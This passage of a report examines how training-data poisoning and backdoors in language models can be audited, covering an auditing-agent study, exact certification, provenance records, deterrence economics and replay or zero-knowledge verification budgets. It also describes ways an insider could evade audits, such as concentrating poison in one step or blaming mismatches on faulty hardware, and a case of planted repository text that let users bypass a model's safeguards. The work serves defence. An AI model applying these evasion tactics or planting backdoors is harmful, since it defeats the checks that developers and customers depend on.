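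Attribution traces a model's behaviour back to the training samples responsible for it. An auditor who finds that a model writes insecure code for one company, for example, could rank the training documents by how much each contributed to that behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne list this as an open problem, but an easier one than general filtering, because there may be few catastrophic behaviours worth searching for.

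Poisoning spread thinly across many documents is hard to trace with any method that scores documents one at a time. If 250 documents planted a backdoor, removing one of them would probably leave it intact, so each document's contribution could look negligible. The auditor would have to score groups of documents, and there are far too many possible groups to try them all. Attribution also can't begin until someone has noticed the behaviour, which may never happen with a backdoor.

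*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an auditing agent that examines the data and the model together. The agent is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, with tools to read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, query the model before and after fine-tuning, run safety tests and execute code. It uses what it finds in the data to decide what to test on the model. In one audit, it worked out a cipher from three training examples, sent the model a harmful question in that cipher and decoded the harmful answer. Each audit ends with a risk score from 0 to 10 for the whole fine-tuning job.

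The agent audited eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs, 20 times each. With every tool available, it detected 56.2% of the harmful jobs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The paper's conclusion rounds the detection rate to 50%. The agent detected 23% when it had access only to the training examples, and 1.4% when it could only question the models.

The false-alarm rate was measured on only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so 1% means a single mistake. When Egler and colleagues allowed no false alarms, the agent with every tool detected just 6.2% of the attacks. Some harmless jobs scored high because ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards. Detection improved when a second agent read the results of ten audits and could investigate further. It detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools.

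In one of the eight datasets, only 1% of the examples were harmful. The agent seldom found them by picking out individual examples, but succeeded once it had a summary covering every part of the data. This is encouraging for fine-tuning datasets, which are fairly small. However, 250 harmful documents in a billion would be 40,000 times as rare, and a summary of a summary could easily omit them.

The agent had the most trouble with subliminal learning, in which harmless-looking number sequences written by a misaligned model pass on its tendencies. When the agent did detect this attack, it often did so because it associated an instruction in the data with a different attack. Banerjee and Aarne later wrote that they knew of no technique for detecting subliminal learning or Phantom Transfer in a dataset.

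### Proving how much harm poison could do

A detector always leaves doubt about what it missed. Exact certification avoids detection altogether and calculates the worst that a limited amount of poison could do. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, express the whole of training as one optimisation problem:

maximise J(θ), where θ = M(D′) and D′ differs from D in at most n examples

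D is the recorded dataset, D′ is an altered version of it, M is the complete training procedure, and θ is the final weights. J measures the harm, such as the number of errors on a test set. The problem can also limit how much each example may change.

A solver finds lower and upper bounds on the harm that the worst possible attack could cause. Each altered dataset it tries gives a level of harm that an attacker could actually achieve. Solving versions of the problem with some constraints loosened gives a limit that no attack can exceed. When the two figures meet, the solver has found the most harmful attack and proved that none is worse. If it runs out of time first, the upper limit still holds, but it may be far above the true maximum.

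The proof applies to one set of initial weights and one order of the data, which suits an audited run because the auditor has a record of both. The auditor doesn't need a clean copy of the dataset. If poison altered at most n examples, the clean version is among the datasets the proof covers. If the model would give the same answer to a question after training on any of those datasets, poison of that size can't be responsible for the answer.

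So far, solvers can prove the exact worst case only for tiny models. Sosnin and colleagues tested single-layer models on 80 to 320 training examples, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a dataset of 100 examples, the solver could prove the exact worst case for up to five changed labels but not for six. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with scale. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels from 100, while the number of ways to choose 250 documents from a billion has more than 1,700 digits.

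A solver can rule out many combinations without trying them, but it has to track how each possible change affects every later step. Each step multiplies unknown weights by other unknown quantities, and in a deeper network every unit adds an on-or-off choice for every example at every step. Earlier methods scale better because they use looser limits throughout, but on these small problems the best they could guarantee was a test accuracy of at least 0%.

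### Provenance records and controlled entry

A provenance record shows where each document came from, when it arrived and who or what has changed it since. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording a stable web address and a date for web material, and the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text. They also recommend logging every filter and edit, keeping the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and requiring more than one person to approve a change. Developers could test their filters by planting known bad samples. If these get through, someone may have tampered with the filter.

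Records of where the data came from are useful mainly because they let an auditor examine sources instead of documents. In the complaints example, each of the 50 false complaints about the kettle may look ordinary, but the records might show that all of them came from one employee's account on the same afternoon, and that none of the supposed customers had bought a kettle. An attacker can spread the poison over many accounts or websites, but has to gain control of each one.

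Data can be unsafe even when the record of its origin is accurate. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, Pliny the Liberator, who put malicious text in public code repositories that DeepSeek later used to train its R1 model. By their account, users could then bypass the model's safeguards. The repositories were genuine. Web addresses can also change owners. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of some 400 million images, by buying expired domains. Fingerprinting each item when it is first collected would reveal a later substitution, but not poison that was there from the start.

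Banerjee and Aarne advise particular care with text that a model wrote for its own training, because subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model. But Phantom Transfer also worked between models from different companies, so a record showing that another model wrote the text isn't enough to treat it as safe.

Controlled entry offers less protection against insiders who have authority over the controls. Requiring two approvals means a dishonest employee needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, but Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security rules. If the company itself is cheating, it may supply a false history along with the data, and a commitment doesn't make that history true. Banerjee and Aarne also say that many of these measures slow work enough to discourage companies from adopting them, and that outside data suppliers still need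 a credible way to show that their data are intact.

Provenance records are probably most valuable once someone has found one poisoned document. The auditor can then collect everything else from the same account, supplier or editing program, and search a few thousand documents instead of a billion. Any other poisoned documents found this way could serve as the verified examples needed for a similarity search.

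## Choosing how often to audit and how much to spend

The right number of replays depends on whether the audit is meant to deter cheating or prevent it. An audit can deter cheating even if it misses most cheats, as long as the penalty is large enough to make cheating not worth the risk. Prevention usually takes far more replays, because the audit must find the poison before anyone uses the model, regardless of what the attacker wants or how little they fear exposure.

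### When cheating pays

Su and colleagues work out when an audit deters a contractor who trains a model for a customer. The contractor leaves a deposit and gets it back, along with the fee, if the run passes. If the run fails, the contractor loses the fee and some or all of the deposit.

Let R be the fee, L the fine taken from the deposit, C the cost of honest training and C′ the cost of dishonest training. V is the private value of a successful cheat, such as what a backdoor is worth to the contractor. The audit rejects a dishonest run with probability p and an honest one with probability f. The expected profits are

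honest: (1 − f)R − C − fL

dishonest: (1 − p)(R + V) − C′ − pL

Subtracting the second from the first shows that honesty pays better when

(p − f)(R + L) > (C − C′) + (1 − p)V

The left side is the fee and fine, multiplied by how much cheating raises the chance of losing them. The right side is the work saved plus the private value, multiplied by the chance of getting away with cheating.

Suppose the fee is $100,000 and honest training costs $80,000. The run has 1,000 segments, and the auditor replays 50 of them. The audit always detects cheating in a segment it replays, but it wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest runs. A contractor who skips 100 segments saves $8,000 but fails the audit more than 99% of the time. Losing the fee is enough to deter this, even without a fine.

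A contractor who plants a backdoor still does all the training, so they save nothing by cheating. If the backdoor is worth $1 million to them, the fine needed to deter the contractor depends on how many segments contain poisoned data.

| Contaminated segments | Chance of rejection | Fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $21 million |
| 10 | 40% | $1.4 million |
| 50 | 93% | None beyond the lost fee |

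The $21 million fine would drive away honest contractors. With a 0.5% chance of a false rejection, it would cost them $105,000 on average, more than the whole fee. In this example, an honest contractor breaks even at a fine of $3.9 million. At that fine, the audit has to reject just over 20% of poisoned runs to deter the attack, which means replaying about 205 segments if only one is contaminated. That is far fewer than the 950 replays needed for a 95% chance of finding that segment, but it is enough only if replaying 205 segments doesn't raise the rate of false rejections.

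Su and colleagues calculate that, for a modelled run of a million steps with segments of 2,000 steps, the deposit falls from $2,436 at an audit rate of 1% to $493 at 5% and $181 at 15%. At those same rates, the audit adds computation equal to 3%, 14% and 42% of the original training. They recommend a rate of 5% or 10%.

These deposits equal $24.34 divided by the audit rate, plus the cost of the audit. Judging from the paper's timings and prices, training the whole run costs about $24. The deposits therefore seem to be set to deter a contractor from skipping the work, without accounting for the value of a backdoor. If a backdoor in one segment were worth $10,000, the deposit would need to be roughly $211,000 at an audit rate of 5%.

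### Why 90% honesty is not enough

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* also aims only to make cheating unprofitable. Its tests used two small image classifiers, each trained in 1,000 stages. Five verifiers replayed the same random sample of stages. The trainer's fee was twice the cost of training, and a trainer who failed the check lost the fee but paid no fine. Checking 50 stages, or 5% of the run, took each verifier 6.1% of the training time when the run was honest. When the sample had ten or more stages, a trainer lost money unless at least 90% of the stages were honest.

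A short calculation gives a similar result. In this scheme, the verifiers expose a false stage about half the time when they check it. A trainer who skips a share s of the stages passes q checks with probability (1 − s/2)^q, so the expected profit, as a multiple of the cost of honest training, is

2(1 − s/2)^q − (1 − s)

With ten checks, skipping 20% of the stages gives a loss of 0.10. Skipping 10% gives a profit of 0.30, still much less than the honest profit of 1.

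The verifiers miss half of the false stages because of a measure that also keeps the verifiers honest. If an audit deters all cheating, the verifiers never find anything, so they can save money by approving every run without checking it, and the audit stops deterring cheating. To prevent this, the trainer runs some stages (a fifth of them in the tests) with one of two alternative random seeds, which does no harm, and seals a list of those stages and their seeds. Verifiers earn a reward for reporting the right seed. A cheating trainer can list a false stage as one of these, but the verifiers then have to guess its seed, and their guesses differ from the list about half the time. The extra replays needed to identify the seeds explain most of the difference between 5% and 6.1%.

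A company could use the same idea to test its own auditors by planting known, harmless deviations. This would show whether the auditors replay the segments and how likely they are to detect a deviation.

The number of checks needed to deter a trainer from skipping work grows little as runs get longer. With the fee and detection rate from the tests, and no competition between trainers, the paper's theorem requires 31 checks for a run of 1,000 stages and 49 for a run of 100,000. If the trainer also risks a fine equal to the fee, two checks are enough for either length.

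Such a small number of checks is enough because the savings from skipping work are proportional to the amount skipped. A trainer who skips one stage in 1,000 saves only a thousandth of the cost. But the gain from planting a backdoor isn't proportional to the number of stages poisoned. A trainer could run 999 stages honestly and poison only one, and in these tests a stage was a full pass through the data. Souly and colleagues planted a strong backdoor with only four fully poisoned batches.

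With 50 checks, the verifiers would expose that one stage 2.5% of the time. The trainer would lose an average of 2.5% of the fee, or 5% of the cost of training, so the attack is profitable if the backdoor is worth more than that. The paper acknowledges that a trainer may profit from a corrupted model. It suggests adding anomaly detection and limiting the harm that a few corrupted epochs can do, but leaves the details to later research.

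### Attackers who ignore fines

Rearranging the condition for a contractor who does all the work gives the rejection rate that deterrence requires:

p > (V + f(R + L)) / (V + R + L)

Suppose the fee and fine together come to $1.1 million and f is 0.5%. To deter an attacker, the audit has to reject 48% of poisoned runs if the backdoor is worth $1 million, and 98.9% if it is worth $100 million. When the backdoor is valuable enough, deterring an attacker takes as many replays as stopping one.

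Fines don't work against some attackers. If an employee poisons the data, any deposit at stake belongs to the company, and the employee may not be able to pay for the damage. The court awarded ByteDance only a sixteenth of what it sought from its former intern. A spy working through a stolen account may never pay anything. Su and colleagues assume that everyone involved is economically rational, which is reasonable for a contractor who has left a deposit but not for a saboteur. Against saboteurs, the auditor should ignore the fine and consider how likely the audit is to find the poison before the model is released.

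### Where and when to check

A uniform sample makes sense when every segment is equally useful to the attacker. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) considers the case where some targets are worth more than others, using the example of a hospital that audits employees' access to patients' records. The auditor announces the probability of auditing each target and the fine for a violation, and the attacker then picks the best target. Fines also hurt the auditor, because fear may make employees less productive.

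Under the auditor's best strategy, every target that might be audited is as attractive to the attacker as the one they choose. Suppose a backdoor is worth $400,000 if the attacker plants it early in training and $800,000 if they plant it late, perhaps because later training would weaken an early one. The auditor can check only one half of the run. If the fine for being caught is $400,000, the auditor should check the late half 60% of the time. The attacker then expects to gain $80,000 from either half, so the attack still pays. Raising the fine to about $566,000 and checking the late half 59% of the time brings the expected gain to zero.

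This model has one audit and one attack. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several audits at once, auditors who can inspect only some of the targets, and a separate fine for each target. That is closer to the situation of a company with one team for replay and another for reading data.

Checking during training creates another difficulty, because a trainer who sees each check can count how many remain. Game theorists model this with recursive inspection games, in which the game remaining after each period is a smaller one of the same kind. Von Stengel has analysed versions with several violations.

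In a simple example, an auditor can inspect only one of a training run's two halves. The trainer gains $1 million by cheating successfully, loses $1 million if caught, and gains nothing by staying honest. If the auditor picks the half by a fair coin toss, the trainer should wait for the second half. Half the time the inspection will already have been used and the trainer can cheat safely. Otherwise the trainer stays honest, so the expected gain is $500,000. The auditor does better to inspect the first half with probability one-third and otherwise save the inspection for the second. Cheating at once and waiting then each give the trainer an expected gain of about $333,000.

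For longer games, let v(n, k) be the trainer's expected gain, in millions, with n periods and k inspections left. If the trainer can cheat only once, the auditor inspects the current period with the probability x that makes cheating now and waiting equally good:

(1 − x) − x = x · v(n − 1, k − 1) + (1 − x) · v(n − 1, k)

With three periods and one inspection, x is one-quarter and the trainer expects to gain $500,000. If the trainer can cheat in every period, the expected gain rises to $750,000, but the best x is still one-quarter. In this example, the auditor doesn't need to know how many violations have already succeeded.

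These games are only a loose model of poisoning, since many small doses may gain the attacker nothing until they add up to a working backdoor. But they show why an auditor with a fixed number of checks, revealed one at a time, should keep some in reserve.

### A budget for 100,000 steps

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate costs for a model with 405 billion weights, trained over 100,000 steps on a budget of $100 million. Each step then costs about $1,000 to run and should cost about the same to replay. Suppose an insider has swapped in 250 undeclared documents, which was enough to create a simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how many single steps the auditor must replay for a 95% chance of finding at least one contaminated step.

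| Placement of the 250 documents | Replays, detection power 100% | Cost | Replays, detection power 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in each of 250 steps | 1,200 | $1.2 million | 11,900 |
| Ten in each of 25 steps | 11,300 | $11.3 million | Out of reach (93% at most) |
| All in one step | 95,000 | $95 million | Out of reach (10% at most) |

The last column is probably too pessimistic for the second and third rows. Ten documents in a step should move the weights about ten times as far as one, so a check that finds a single document 10% of the time might nearly always find ten. In that case, the auditor would need about 11,900 replays against the first placement and 11,300 against the second, and the insider would gain little by choosing between them.

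The insider would be safest putting all the poison into one step, but the Pythia results suggest that even a full batch of poison gives an unreliable backdoor. An insider with plenty of poison could fill four batches instead. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the auditor would have to replay about 52,700 steps, more than half the run.

An auditor with a fixed budget can instead calculate the chance of finding at least one contaminated step. Spending 5% of the training cost pays for 5,000 replays. If the checks are perfect, these will almost certainly find at least one of 250 contaminated steps. The chance is about 72% if there are 25 contaminated steps and 19% if there are four. With a detection power of 10%, the chance for 250 steps falls to 71%.

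Most published audit rates fall between 1%, the rate in Training Witnesses, and 10%, the top of Su and colleagues' range. If 25 steps are contaminated, auditing 1% of steps finds at least one of them 22% of the time, and auditing 10% does so 93% of the time. If only four are contaminated, the chances are 4% and 34%. These rates can protect against widely scattered poison if the checks are sensitive, but not against an insider who fills a few batches with it.

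Several of these schemes also use committees of verifiers. If five verifiers each take 6.1% of the training time, together they take about 31%. A single trusted auditor could use the same computation to check about five times as many stages. A customer who fears a corrupt auditor should accept the duplicated work, while a company searching for its own insider may prefer to check more stages.

### False alarms in the budget

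Low detection power makes auditing expensive partly because it requires many checks. If an audit makes 11,900 replays and false alarms must stay within 5% of honest runs, each check can wrongly flag an honest step only about four times in a million. Pooling evidence across replays may be a better use of the money than loosening the tolerance to meet that limit.

Faulty hardware can also cause false alarms. Processors occasionally produce wrong results without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would have roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors. If each error falls in a different step, 1,200 random replays of an honest run would include between one and 12 of the affected steps. Even bit-for-bit replay would flag those steps, and replaying them again wouldn't clear them, because the original calculation was wrong.

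A poisoner could blame each contaminated step on a bad chip, but an auditor who treated every mismatch as proof of cheating would wrongly accuse many honest trainers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list distinguishing hardware faults from tampering as an open problem. An auditor could look for a common cause, such as one failing machine, or test whether all the mismatches push the model in the same direction.

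### Segment length and storage

Checking a single step requires the weights from before and after it. A copy of the weights in this example takes up 810 gigabytes, so storing all 100,000 copies would take 81 petabytes. Saving one copy every 100 steps reduces this to 810 terabytes. Including the optimizer state could at least triple either figure.

Longer segments don't necessarily increase the amount of replay. If the insider scatters 250 documents at random, they land in about 221 of the 1,000 segments. Replaying 12 segments gives a 95% chance of including a contaminated one and takes 1,200 steps, the same number as before. But if the noise from 100 steps lowers the chance of detecting the poison in a contaminated segment to 10%, the auditor needs to replay about 135 segments, or 13,500 steps, for a 95% chance of detection.

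Auditing by segment also helps an insider who knows where the segments begin and end, because they can put all the poison in one. If the 25 contaminated steps from the table all lie in one segment, the auditor has to replay 950 segments for a 95% chance of including it. An auditor who samples single steps has to replay 11,300 of them for the same chance of finding a contaminated step. The denser poison should at least make the contaminated segment easier to recognise.

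If the trainer keeps only fingerprints between checkpoints and regenerates the weights on request, the cost of an audit depends on which steps the auditor picks. If the auditor picks 1,200 steps at random from the whole run, the trainer has to repeat about 42,000 steps to regenerate the weights for those steps, which costs $42 million.

Picking 12 segments at random and checking each of their steps separately takes far less compute. The trainer and the auditor each repeat 1,200 steps, and each comparison contains the noise of only one step. If every single-step check works, the chance of finding randomly scattered poisoned documents stays at about 95%. The audit could still miss poison packed into a few segments, so part of the budget might go to checking steps or segments with an unusual loss or weight change.

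Moving the evidence can be as hard as storing it. Su and colleagues calculate that, at a 5% audit rate, each committee member would receive 8.83 tebibytes if segments were one step long and 4.53 gibibytes if they were 2,000 steps long. Their modelled run trained only 25 million weights. For a model thousands of times larger, the auditor would probably have to work in the trainer's data centre.

### Auditing early or at the end

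A single audit after training gives an insider who is poisoning the data no early warning, but by then the company has spent the whole $100 million. If the insider started at the beginning of training, the company may have to discard the entire run.

Suppose the auditor instead divides the 1,200 single-step checks into ten groups of 120 and runs one group after each tenth of the run. If the insider spreads the 250 documents evenly and every check is perfect, each audit has a 26% chance of finding one. The auditor has a 60% chance of finding poison before the run is a third complete, and still has about a 95% chance overall. On average, a poisoned run stops or finishes after 37% of its steps, which saves about $63 million compared with a final audit.

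Waiting until after these early audits is no safer for the insider. If the insider saves all the poisoned documents for the last tenth of the run and puts them in 250 different steps, the final 120 checks have the same 95% chance of finding one. This is because each tenth gets the same number of checks, and the auditor draws them only after the trainer has sealed that part of the record. An auditor who did more of the checks at the start would catch early attacks sooner but would be less likely to catch late ones.

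The audit of the last part of the training run has to finish before the company releases the model. Releasing first to save time and fining whoever was responsible later makes sense only if the audit's purpose is deterrence.

### Proving the training cryptographically

Replay requires an auditor who is allowed to see the weights and data. A zero-knowledge proof would let a trainer show that a calculation is correct without revealing either. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the trainer first commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a description of the model. During training, the trainer fingerprints six intermediate results per layer at every step, and a separate device fingerprints the traffic between machines. When the auditor picks a step, the trainer repeats it and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the results follow from the committed inputs.

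Proving one complete step of the 405-billion-weight model would take an estimated seven hours on 1,024 graphics processors and cost about $14,000. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost about $1.4 billion, or 14 times as much as the training. Ordinary replay costs $1,000 per step, a fourteenth as much for the same coverage.

One proposal for saving money is to mix different kinds of proof: ten covering complete steps, 100 covering chains of six layers, 500 covering parts of single layers, and 10,000 covering single operations. The total is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget. This mix offers little protection against scattered poison. If 250 steps were contaminated, the ten complete-step proofs would have only a 2.5% chance of covering any of them. Most of the smaller proofs wouldn't help, because a layer passes the test if it processes an undeclared document correctly. To expose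 the undeclared document, a proof has to connect the batch to the committed dataset.

Their method for detecting secret extra data has the same limitation. If the trainer uses a times as much data as declared, Q random checks of the inputs find the excess with probability

1 − a^(−Q)

Seven checks give a 99% chance of detecting a trainer who doubled the data, and 49 checks give the same chance if the trainer added 10%. In a run with four million tokens per step, 250 poisoned documents of about 1,700 tokens each make up about a millionth of the data. By the same formula, a 95% chance of detecting them takes almost three million checks.

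Even the proof of a complete step relies on sampling. By default, it checks 4,605 entries of each large result, which is almost certain to reveal an error that affects 1% of them. One document is about 0.04% of a four-million-token batch, so a sample of that size from the batch would miss it about one time in seven. The auditor can reduce this risk by sampling more entries.

The design would also slow training by about 2% to 10%, which would cost $2 million to $10 million. Most of this slowdown comes from making the processors add numbers in a fixed order, which took 1.6% to 8.2% longer in tests on a model with seven billion weights. Fixing the order would also make ordinary replay exact on the same type of processor. A company that trusts its auditor could therefore get most of the improvement in detection without the proofs. The proofs are more useful between rivals, such as two governments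 that want to check each other's training without sharing secrets.

These costs are still projections. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype to take about three years. They know of no zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full training step in the number format that processors use, and they call producing one the riskiest part of the plan. Such a proof would be a first even for a model with a million weights. The design doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that send each token through only some of their parts. Like replay, it would miss poison in the declared data.
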